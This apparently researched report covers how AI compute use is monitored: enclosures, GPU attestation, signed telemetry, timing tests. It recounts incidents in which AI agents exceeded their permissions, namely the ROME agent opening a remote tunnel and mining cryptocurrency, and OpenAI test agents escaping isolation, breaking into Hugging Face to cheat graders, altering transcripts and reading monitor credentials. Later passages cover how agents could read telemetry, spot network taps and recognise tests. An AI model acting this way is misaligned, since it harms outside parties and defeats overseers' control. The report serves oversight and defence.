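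| Cooling water | A transparent tank in which the water falls through air, with electrical grounding |
| Hidden signals in optical fibres | Equipment owned by the verifier that receives the light and sends it on afresh |
| Hidden hardware and tunnels | Unannounced inspections, X-rays, and a glass plate under each rack that shatters if anyone drills into it |

Jammers don't have to stop the verifier's own sensors from working. The verifier can briefly switch a jammer off without warning and take a reading, or it can subtract the jammer's noise from a recording, since only the verifier knows exactly what the jammer sent.

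Power cables show how much the layers depend on one another. Filters have to let through the slow alternation that delivers the electricity, which leaves some room for signals. MIRI's figures for a group of eight racks with 64 power cables imply that filters alone would leave between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. Adding noise reduces this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would together leak 3.2 kilobits per second, which alone would use up most of the allowance.

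At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each would take more than three years. MIRI also considers such rates useless for coordinating ordinary training between racks. But the allowance seems to apply to each enclosure, and a site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 170 enclosures of eight 72-GPU racks. If an operator could collect the leaks from all of them, the total would be around 870 kilobits per second, several times the rate needed, by Cankaya's calculation, to secretly remove a ten-thousandth of the site's output. The building's perimeter would then have to stop what escapes from the enclosures.

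MIRI puts the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Power filters are probably the largest item, and their bulk price is hard to predict. Guards and inspections cost extra, and thorough inspections are expensive. Taking apart ten $4 million racks would put $40 million of hardware out of use, perhaps permanently. If someone had tampered with a tenth of the racks, the sampling formula gives a 65% chance that those ten would include at least one tampered rack.

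The design relies on the operator's fear of being caught. MIRI assumes an operator who wants to appear compliant and loses everything if a single violation is discovered, so each additional sensor or surprise inspection makes cheating riskier. A government prepared to abandon the agreement would be less deterred. Nobody has built the enclosure yet. The study was a three-week review of published research, and MIRI expects governments to want a prototype, and a serious attempt to defeat it, before they trust the design. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio emissions from standard equipment and with power cables, because an operator could exploit both without hiding any extra hardware.

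## Alarms that have caught AI agents

Network taps of this kind still exist mostly as designs, but AI companies already run ordinary security software on their networks. At least twice, its alarms have exposed AI agents doing things nobody had asked for. The first case involved researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and the second involved OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Both times, the alarms came from software that monitors networks and online services. No physical sensors, such as power probes, were involved, so the cases are evidence about how people handle warnings from outside a model, but not about how accurate physical measurements are.

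### A firewall alert during training

ROME is an open model that works as an agent, writing code and operating computers. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, "not from training curves", the charts used to follow a run. The firewall flagged a burst of rule violations by the training servers. The servers had tried to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of their traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

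The team met urgently and treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network rule or an outside attack. This was a sensible first guess, because a firewall can identify the server that opened a connection but not whether a person, a faulty script or a model caused it. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team gives no dates, so it is unclear how long it took to suspect the model.

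The team found the cause by comparing the times of the firewall alerts with the training system's records of what the agent had done. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. On a large system, matching times would not be enough to identify the cause. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once. If 10,000 agents are working and a tenth of them are running a command at any moment, about 1,000 agents could have caused each alert. Some agent would be running code during every alert even if an outside attacker had caused them all. Knowing which server was involved narrows the search, but the decisive evidence was the content of the logs, which showed the agent starting the actions that produced the traffic.

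The agent had opened a connection that let an outside computer access the system remotely, and had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. The team attributes both to reinforcement learning, though it is unclear how mining would have raised the agent's scores. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check this account. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The team has since tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

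The mining is the case a physical sensor would most likely have caught. Rahman and Tajdari's counter-based detector included mining among its examples, and a chip that mines when it should be training is not doing its declared work.

### Three alarms at OpenAI and one at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated through a message board they had improvised on an internal server for software packages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

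Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected the incident, so that part of the history comes from the company's own account. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, did help validate its key findings, though.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
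| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections | OpenAI's on-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server failed under heavy use by agents, and a monitoring alert followed | OpenAI's incident responders | Found a break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
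| In the days before 16 July | Suspicious events across Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's security staff | Stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to the systems that control identities and access | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service | Both companies | Linked the two investigations |

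The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July, two weeks after the port-sweep alert. Responders had traced that alert to the right evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, but the nature of the test may have made the alert look harmless. How much an alert should raise suspicion depends on how often it also occurs during permitted work:

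odds after the alert = odds before it × *P*(alert | out of bounds) / *P*(alert | within bounds).

If one run in 100 is out of bounds, and 90% of such runs set off the alert but so do 30% of permitted hacking tests, an alert raises the probability that a run is out of bounds from 1% to about 3%. On servers where only one permitted job in 1,000 sets it off, the same alert would raise the probability to about 90%. The frequent false alarms only partly excuse the responders, because they had also found the message board, and no legitimate ExploitGym solution required one.

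The second alarm was a side effect of the agents' heavy use of the package server. While restoring the server, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication, even though responders had identified the board on 27 June. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

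### How the two companies matched their evidence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through its security readings, and that a combination of several signals revealed the intruder. Many of those signals must have been weak individually. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An alarm triggered only by damage to the cloud systems might therefore not have gone off.

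Reports differ on how long the attack lasted. The Decoder gives two and a half days, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* gives four and a half. The shorter figure fits 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI says the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. The longer one probably includes the preparations from 9 July. Hugging Face noted that the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and it later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that someone responded to an alert too late, though the company doesn't say how long the delay was.

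To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face used language models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used or who ran it. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

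On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's security tool raised the third alarm, over activity inside the company's own systems. According to OpenAI, this activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, this alarm would not have sounded, and discovering their role might have depended on Hugging Face tracing the attack to OpenAI.

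Three details connected the investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Neither company could have made these matches from its own alarm alone. By then, 23 days had passed since the port-sweep alert and nine since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

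A power meter would probably not have revealed the attack sooner, because the agents were running inference and OpenAI expected the evaluation to be running. Attacking another company differed from solving the test in where the agents sent their commands, which network and service monitors can record.

### From an alarm to a response

None of these alarms relied on reports from the agents. The way people handled the alarms delayed OpenAI most. Kimpson's power monitor usually reacted within seconds, but that speed would have saved little time in a process that took more than three weeks. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames incident response. Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) traces the missed chances back to the observation in late May.

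Commercial pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. On-call staff at a company in such a hurry would have had a reason to hesitate before stopping a test, though the emails don't explain the advice of 27 June.

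How staff classified the problem also mattered, because fixing a software flaw ends an incident if the flaw is the cause, but not if the cause is a model that keeps looking for ways around its limits. Both the ROME team and OpenAI began by looking for a security fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. In early July OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

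The most severe alerts from OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt an entire type of evaluation at once, and to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

Such a rule is only workable if false alarms are rare. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours. At that rate, staff watching 1,000 chips would face about 114 false alarms an hour, and they would soon ignore the alarms or raise the threshold.

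OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement after the event, knowing what to look for, and the port-sweep alert had come much earlier. But the written reasoning would have been harder to dismiss than a port sweep, because OpenAI found that the models described their attempts to deceive the automated graders very openly. That advantage will shrink if newer models put less incriminating material in their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already does.

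### Records that can explain an alarm

In both cases, investigators needed a record of the agents' actions before they could explain an alarm. The agents must also be unable to tamper with that record. METR found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. A firewall log or network tap provides a second record to compare with the transcripts, as the ROME team did using firewall timestamps.

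The second record needs protection too. On 19 July, between the alarm at 12:03 and the first shutdowns at 17:37, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool. But an agent that gains enough control of a network could eventually disable the software alarms on it. A separate physical sensor would avoid that weakness.

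Reading the records is a large task. METR received about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. A company running tens of thousands of agents therefore needs both a complete log and a way to find the few relevant minutes in it while there is still time to act.

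### Incidents without an alarm

A list of known cases can't show how often alarms work, because it leaves out undetected incidents. The two known cases could mean there were about four incidents in total, if alarms catch half of them, or about 40, if alarms catch one in 20.

Some agent activity at OpenAI went unnoticed at the time. Investigators there later found that agents had written their first unexpected file to the package server on 20 April, 68 days before the port-sweep alert. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its review was finding a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. These included four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack and a few from other evaluations. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during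 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The detected agents were also conspicuous. ROME's broke firewall rules in bursts, and OpenAI's overloaded a server that other work depended on. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. An agent that knew about the security monitors and worked slowly to avoid detection would have been harder to catch, and neither case shows whether the alarms would have caught it.

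## Making readings hard to forge

During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read credentials for a security tool's sensors, and an intruder with such credentials might be able to feed the tool false data. GPU telemetry has a similar weakness when the operator wants to hide something. A power reading passes through five stages before it contributes to a verdict, and someone who controls any one stage may be able to change the verdict.

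### From sensor to verdict

Suppose a GPU is training a model and drawing 600 watts. A sensor on its circuit board measures the current. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, converts the measurement to watts. The driver, which connects the GPU to the rest of the computer, fetches the number, and a monitoring program obtains it through NVML. The program sends it over a network to the verifier, where a classifier combines it with other readings and labels the chip as training or not.

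A person with access to the circuit board could alter what the sensor measures. Modified firmware could also report 150 watts regardless of the measurement. High-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 guard against modified firmware with secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a precisely timed voltage disturbance can defeat secure boot on chips that lack protection against it.

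The driver and NVML are easier targets because they run on the operator's computer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of that computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Someone could also replace the reading on the network or replay an earlier one, or substitute a classifier at the verifier's end that labels everything as inference.

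### Three guarantees and a one-time number

Rahman and Tajdari's detector works only if none of this happens, so they want the hardware to provide three guarantees when the operator is the suspect. First, the monitoring program should get its counter values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a secured area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Second, a key built into the hardware should sign the readings sent to the verifier, with protection against replay. Third, the hardware should confirm that the monitoring program, its feature calculations and its classifier are the approved versions. A cloud provider checking its customers needs these guarantees less, because the customers don't control the host's software.

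A digital signature uses two matching keys. The chip keeps the private key, and anyone may have the public one. The chip computes

*σ* = Sign(private key, reading and nonce),

and the verifier uses the public key to check that *σ* belongs to exactly that message. The nonce is a random number that the verifier uses only once.

Suppose the verifier asks for a reading and sends the nonce 7041. The chip replies "600 watts, 7041" and adds its signature. If someone changes 600 to 150 on the way, the signature no longer matches. The operator might instead send "90 watts, 5523", a genuine reply that the chip signed last night while idle. That signature is valid, but the verifier rejects the reply because the nonce is wrong.

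Real nonces are much longer than four digits. A verifier who sent a random four-digit nonce every second would use nearly all 10,000 of them within a day, and the operator could save the replies and reuse them when nonces repeated.

Signing protects a reading only from the moment the chip signs it. If the operator's software changes a reading from 600 to 150 before then, the chip will sign the false number, and the signature will be valid. Signed transmission therefore also needs the protected read path. The verifier needs a complete list of the site's chips too, because accurate readings from one GPU give no information about another that the operator never declared.

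### What Nvidia's chips can sign

Researchers call such protections hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that let others check or limit its use. Some need no new hardware because firmware or driver changes can build on security features that chips already have (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

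Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already offer attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and what software it runs. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the steps. The verifier generates a nonce (a number used only once) and sends a request through NVML and the driver to a processor on the GPU. The processor returns signed measurements, which are fingerprints of the firmware and driver. The verifier checks the signature against the GPU's certificate and compares the measurements with reference values. The operator controls the software that relays the request, but that software can't alter the answer without invalidating the signature.

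According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the attestation result identifies the GPU's model and the individual device, and gives its driver and firmware versions. It also shows whether the measurements and the nonce match, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging functions are enabled. It contains no readings of power, temperature or utilisation. A GPU can therefore pass attestation even if a program that later handles its power readings changes them from 600 watts to 150.

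Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects both telemetry and attestation. A program on each server streams power, temperature and utilisation readings to Nvidia, while attestation runs daily or on demand. Nvidia says the GPU signs the attestation evidence but doesn't mention a signature for the power readings. At one reading per second, 86,400 readings would arrive between daily checks. Attestation in this service works only on the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin, so Hopper GPUs such as the H100 send only telemetry. Nvidia has published the program's source code, which lets customers see what it collects but doesn't stop a customer from running an altered copy.

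In December 2025 Nvidia presented the service as optional and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. The aim was to combat smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses communication delays to help check where they are.

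Such delays are hard to fake in one direction. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains the principle: a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds limits the distance *d* to

*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without moving the chip's signing key. Nvidia is adding on-site inspections too, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, presumably because software on a customer's server can't settle the question alone.

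Attestation now covers larger systems. Intel supports it for groups of H100 or B200 GPUs, together with the protected virtual machine that uses them (Intel, 2026). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes confidential computing across a whole 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, and Nvidia reports that the platform's chips are in full production. Some network cards and the switches that connect GPUs can also attest to their firmware, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

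A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it, so a verifier who treated every failure as cheating could wrongly accuse the owner. Nvidia warns that when technicians deactivate a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, the repair changes the measurements. Older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPU fails the check even though it works properly.

A pass is not conclusive either. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing protects against advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already found practical, low-cost ways to break it. An operator suspected by a foreign government has the chips in its own building and plenty of time to attack them.

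| Stage | How the reading can go wrong | What would protect it | What current Nvidia systems offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Someone alters the circuit | A sealed enclosure, or a separate meter for comparison | A reading, without proof that the circuit is intact |
| Firmware | Modified firmware reports a false number | Secure boot and attestation | Both |
| Driver and NVML | The operator's software replaces the number | A protected read path | Attestation of the driver, but not of the number |
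| Transmission | Someone substitutes or replays readings | Signatures and nonces | Both for attestation, but apparently neither for power readings |
| Classifier | Someone replaces it, or it misjudges honest readings | Verified software, and tests on honest work | Attestation for a protected virtual machine in which it could run |

### Timing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the operator may have modified both the server and the GPU, so the verifier can't rely on counters or attestation. They give the GPU a task and time the answer from outside. If other work occupies the parts of the chip that the task needs, the answer takes longer. They designed four tasks and tried them on Nvidia's T4, an older and smaller GPU, and on the H100.

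In one task, the verifier sends a random number, and the GPU guesses inputs until one, combined with this number, gives a hash below a target. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* guesses on average. On the T4, running a small language model at the same time lengthened the searches, and running a larger one lengthened them further. But search times also vary by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average of *n* searches has a typical error of 1/√*n* of the mean. The verifier therefore needs about 100 searches to measure the mean time to within 10%.

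A long chain of squarings gives steadier times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. Monfared and colleagues ran many such chains in parallel and found that competing language models slowed them measurably. However, this task uses the GPU's general-purpose units, while most AI arithmetic runs on its matrix units.

To test the matrix units, the verifier asks the GPU to multiply large random matrices. On the H100, larger language models slowed this task more than smaller ones did. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. If the GPU returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

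*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 35 trillion multiplications, while one test of the product takes about 3.2 billion. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five that Monfared and colleagues used.

The memory test produced the clearest result. The verifier first stores 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory. Later it sends a fresh nonce and asks for a hash that depends on both the nonce and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data into the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch them over a much slower connection. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's memory speed at about 3,000 gigabytes per second and the slower connection at 128. Reading the data once would therefore take

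60/3,000 = 0.02 seconds or 60/128 ≈ 0.47 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues measured a gap of more than 0.35 seconds, and the two cases remained easy to tell apart when the verifier was on another machine.

They sent these tests after random waits of up to two minutes, so that the operator could not prepare for them. If the data are missing for *t* seconds, starting at a random moment, the chance that a test arrives in that time is

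1 − (1 − *t*/120)².

This gives 16% for 10 seconds and 75% for a minute. Over two minutes, a test is certain.

The memory test used little extra power and barely slowed a language model running alongside it, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory. The other three tasks ran continuously and noticeably raised power use. The guessing game and the squarings also reduced how many tokens the model could process per second. A company would be reluctant to give up that much capacity across a large fleet.

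None of the tasks shows what else the GPU is doing. Permitted inference slows them just as hidden training does, so a slow answer is suspicious only when the operator has declared the GPU idle or lightly used. The memory test exposed a 72-billion-weight model because the model and the test data did not fit in memory together, but a small enough model would fit in the remaining space.

Another GPU might also do the task. Monfared and colleagues suggest checking tiny rounding differences in the answer, which can confirm the model of GPU that produced it but not the individual chip. The researchers set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a busy chip. They also do not present the tests as proof that any particular computation ran correctly. The tests are most useful for catching contradictions, such as when counters show that a chip is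 idle but its answers arrive late.

### A trusted processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that would supply the missing guarantees. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, have two main parts. A small "guarantee processor" measures what the AI chip is doing, checks it against agreed rules, and signs a certificate if the work complies. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering. The developer's data can stay inside, because the verifier needs only the certificate. Publishing the processor's design would let rival governments check it for backdoors and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

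How much the guarantee processor can verify depends on where it is placed. A separate device could take external measurements, and a prototype already measures power at high resolution. In a stronger design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it has little need to rely on the chip's reports. A modified network card might do this on existing servers, at least for traffic between them.

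Data leaving the enclosure would need encryption so that nobody could read or change them. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, which can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs. At about 75 operations per byte, encryption would take

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

of the chip's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Dedicated circuits could take over that work.

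If inspectors only need to verify past work, the enclosure just has to be tamper-evident, meaning that a break-in leaves a trace they can find. Enforcing promises about future work would also require the enclosure to disable the chip before an intruder could bypass the rules.

In one design, the device derives its signing key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall. These properties vary slightly and randomly from one mesh to another. Drilling through the mesh changes them and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign certificates. The verifier would notice the missing signatures without visiting the site.

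Manufacturers have protected small security chips this way for decades, but AI chips produce far more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out without also letting tools in. Repairs are another difficulty. Suppose 5% of GPUs need attention each year. An enclosure around a single GPU would then have a 5% chance of needing to be opened that year, while one around 72 GPUs would have a chance of

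1 − 0.95<sup>72</sup> ≈ 98%.

Spare GPUs inside a larger enclosure could postpone repairs. Larger enclosures are also quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but a single break-in would expose more hardware.

Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break the best current enclosures, though nobody knows what this would cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues likewise treat protection against state-level attackers as an open problem. A high cost per device would still help, since a government hiding a large training run would have to break into thousands of enclosures and conceal the damage.

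Timing may be the bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build the devices into new chips, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, these periods add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, so they would end around the end of 2028 at the earliest, even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025. Adding devices to existing servers would be faster, but such devices are easier to disconnect from the chips they monitor.

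### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones most relevant to trustworthy readings:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable | Coarse power monitoring, workload classification with a cooperative operator, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Classification that withstands evasion, attestation built on commercial chips, software checks of a chip's location |
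| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, attestation of what a training run did, flexHEGs |
| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

Ansari considered attestation unsuited to large training runs because confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs together. Intel's and Nvidia's systems now support this. Nvidia's new rule for overseas cloud companies has also brought software location checks into use, but neither change provides a signed record of what a training run did.

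Existing counters are the cheapest starting point, but Ansari rates them the weakest against a hostile operator because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. They suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies. For an international agreement, Ansari prefers enclosed flexHEG-type processors.

The protection needed also depends on the attacker. A company avoiding a reporting rule would mostly look for software weaknesses, which signed firmware and secure boot can largely address. A well-funded group might attack some chips physically. A state could take chips apart and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacturing a more serious threat from states, because it would affect every chip in a production run. The proposed standard resembles nuclear inspection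 in that tampering should leave evidence inspectors can find later, even if it remains possible.

### The chain behind an outside probe

If the verifier uses its own external current probe, the readings don't pass through the firmware, driver or NVML, so the remaining weaknesses are mostly physical. Someone could move the probe to the wrong cable or tamper with the recorder. The verifier therefore needs access to the hardware, seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened the equipment, and inspectors to check the seals.

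Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Data centres usually have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating seals on a large share of a data centre's chips undetected would be difficult. Inspectors could also make unannounced visits to check a probe against a reference instrument, which would reveal a fault or a crude substitution.

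If a probe's readings cross the operator's network, the recorder still has to sign them and include a nonce, as a chip would. The classifier can still make mistakes, and the verifier still has to know that the recordings used to set the classifier's threshold contain only permitted work. The probe also can't identify the chip at the other end of the cable, though attestation can.

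## Whether a capable AI system could notice and adapt

Seals and signatures protect readings mainly from the people who run the hardware. An AI agent trying to hide its activity would be in a weaker position than those people, since it cannot move a probe or open an enclosure. But it may work on the monitored machines all day, and may have learned about the monitors from papers that describe them. How much it could hide depends on whether it can read the signals, suspects that someone else is reading them, and can change them.

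### Who can read the meters

A model that only produces text has no access to power or traffic data, but an agent that can run commands on a machine with a GPU often has some. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi mentions no special permission for querying power, temperature or utilisation. Changing the power limit or clock speeds requires root, the administrator account on Linux, so an ordinary program can usually read these settings but not change them.

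Software without special privileges can already learn a lot from a chip's telemetry. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary account to record a GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second. Their classifier used these readings to identify the family of a language model running on the chip 95% of the time. When they reported this to Nvidia, the company replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs divided among several customers, but not every operator does. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an A100 divided in this way. A process without root access, confined to a container with one small slice of the chip, could still read the whole chip's power draw. They tested only one machine, so this doesn't show how common such access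 is.

Nvidia is stricter about access to the detailed performance counters that *Wave* relies on. Its drivers began blocking ordinary users from these counters after researchers published an attack in 2018, according to Nvidia's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*. Administrators can restore access for one user, a group or everyone.

Linux similarly let any logged-in user read the energy counters in Intel's main processors from 2013 until November 2020, when the developers restricted them to root. The Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 5.9.8* (2020) explains that ordinary users "can use this data to form a security attack". Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes a second defence, which adds random noise to the readings. In its example, a program uses 169 or 171 joules depending on its data, but the counter may show anything from 165 to 185 in either case.

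Such noise also affects a legitimate monitor that reads the same counter. Intel found that the noise typically changes power readings by less than 2% over one second, but by 5–15% over a tenth of a second. It would therefore have little effect on a slow monitor but would obscure much of the signal from a brief optimizer update. An outside probe avoids this trade-off, because the operator can close the software counters to agents without affecting the verifier's measurements.

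These restrictions work only while the agent lacks root access. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a research cluster in July 2026. An agent with such rights could read every counter on the machines it controlled, but it would still have no access to the readings from a separate probe or network tap.

A capable AI system might still find indirect signs of a tap. A passive splitter dims the light on a cable by about half a decibel, and network equipment commonly reports how much light it receives. An agent that administered the switches could notice the drop if someone installed the splitter while the agent was watching. Installing taps before giving agents access to the cluster would remove that clue.

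### How often models recognise a test

Researchers have measured how well models recognise tests and how they respond when told about monitoring, but apparently only in text-based experiments. None of the studies below used a power meter or a network tap.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave a score of 0.8.

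They summarised the results using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall, and Anthropic has since released several newer models.

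Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the questions raised the possibility of a test. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's traffic. The choice of conversations affects the scores. In a separate experiment, the model that had written the answers accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

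Models may internally distinguish tests from real prompts even when nobody asks them to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they use it.

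Written reasoning gives a better idea of what models consider unprompted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the older model o3 through part of its training in an OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The share of alignment test attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment training. o3 also reasoned about being caught. In one case, it had instructions not to use code and concluded that someone would be able to see it had run some.

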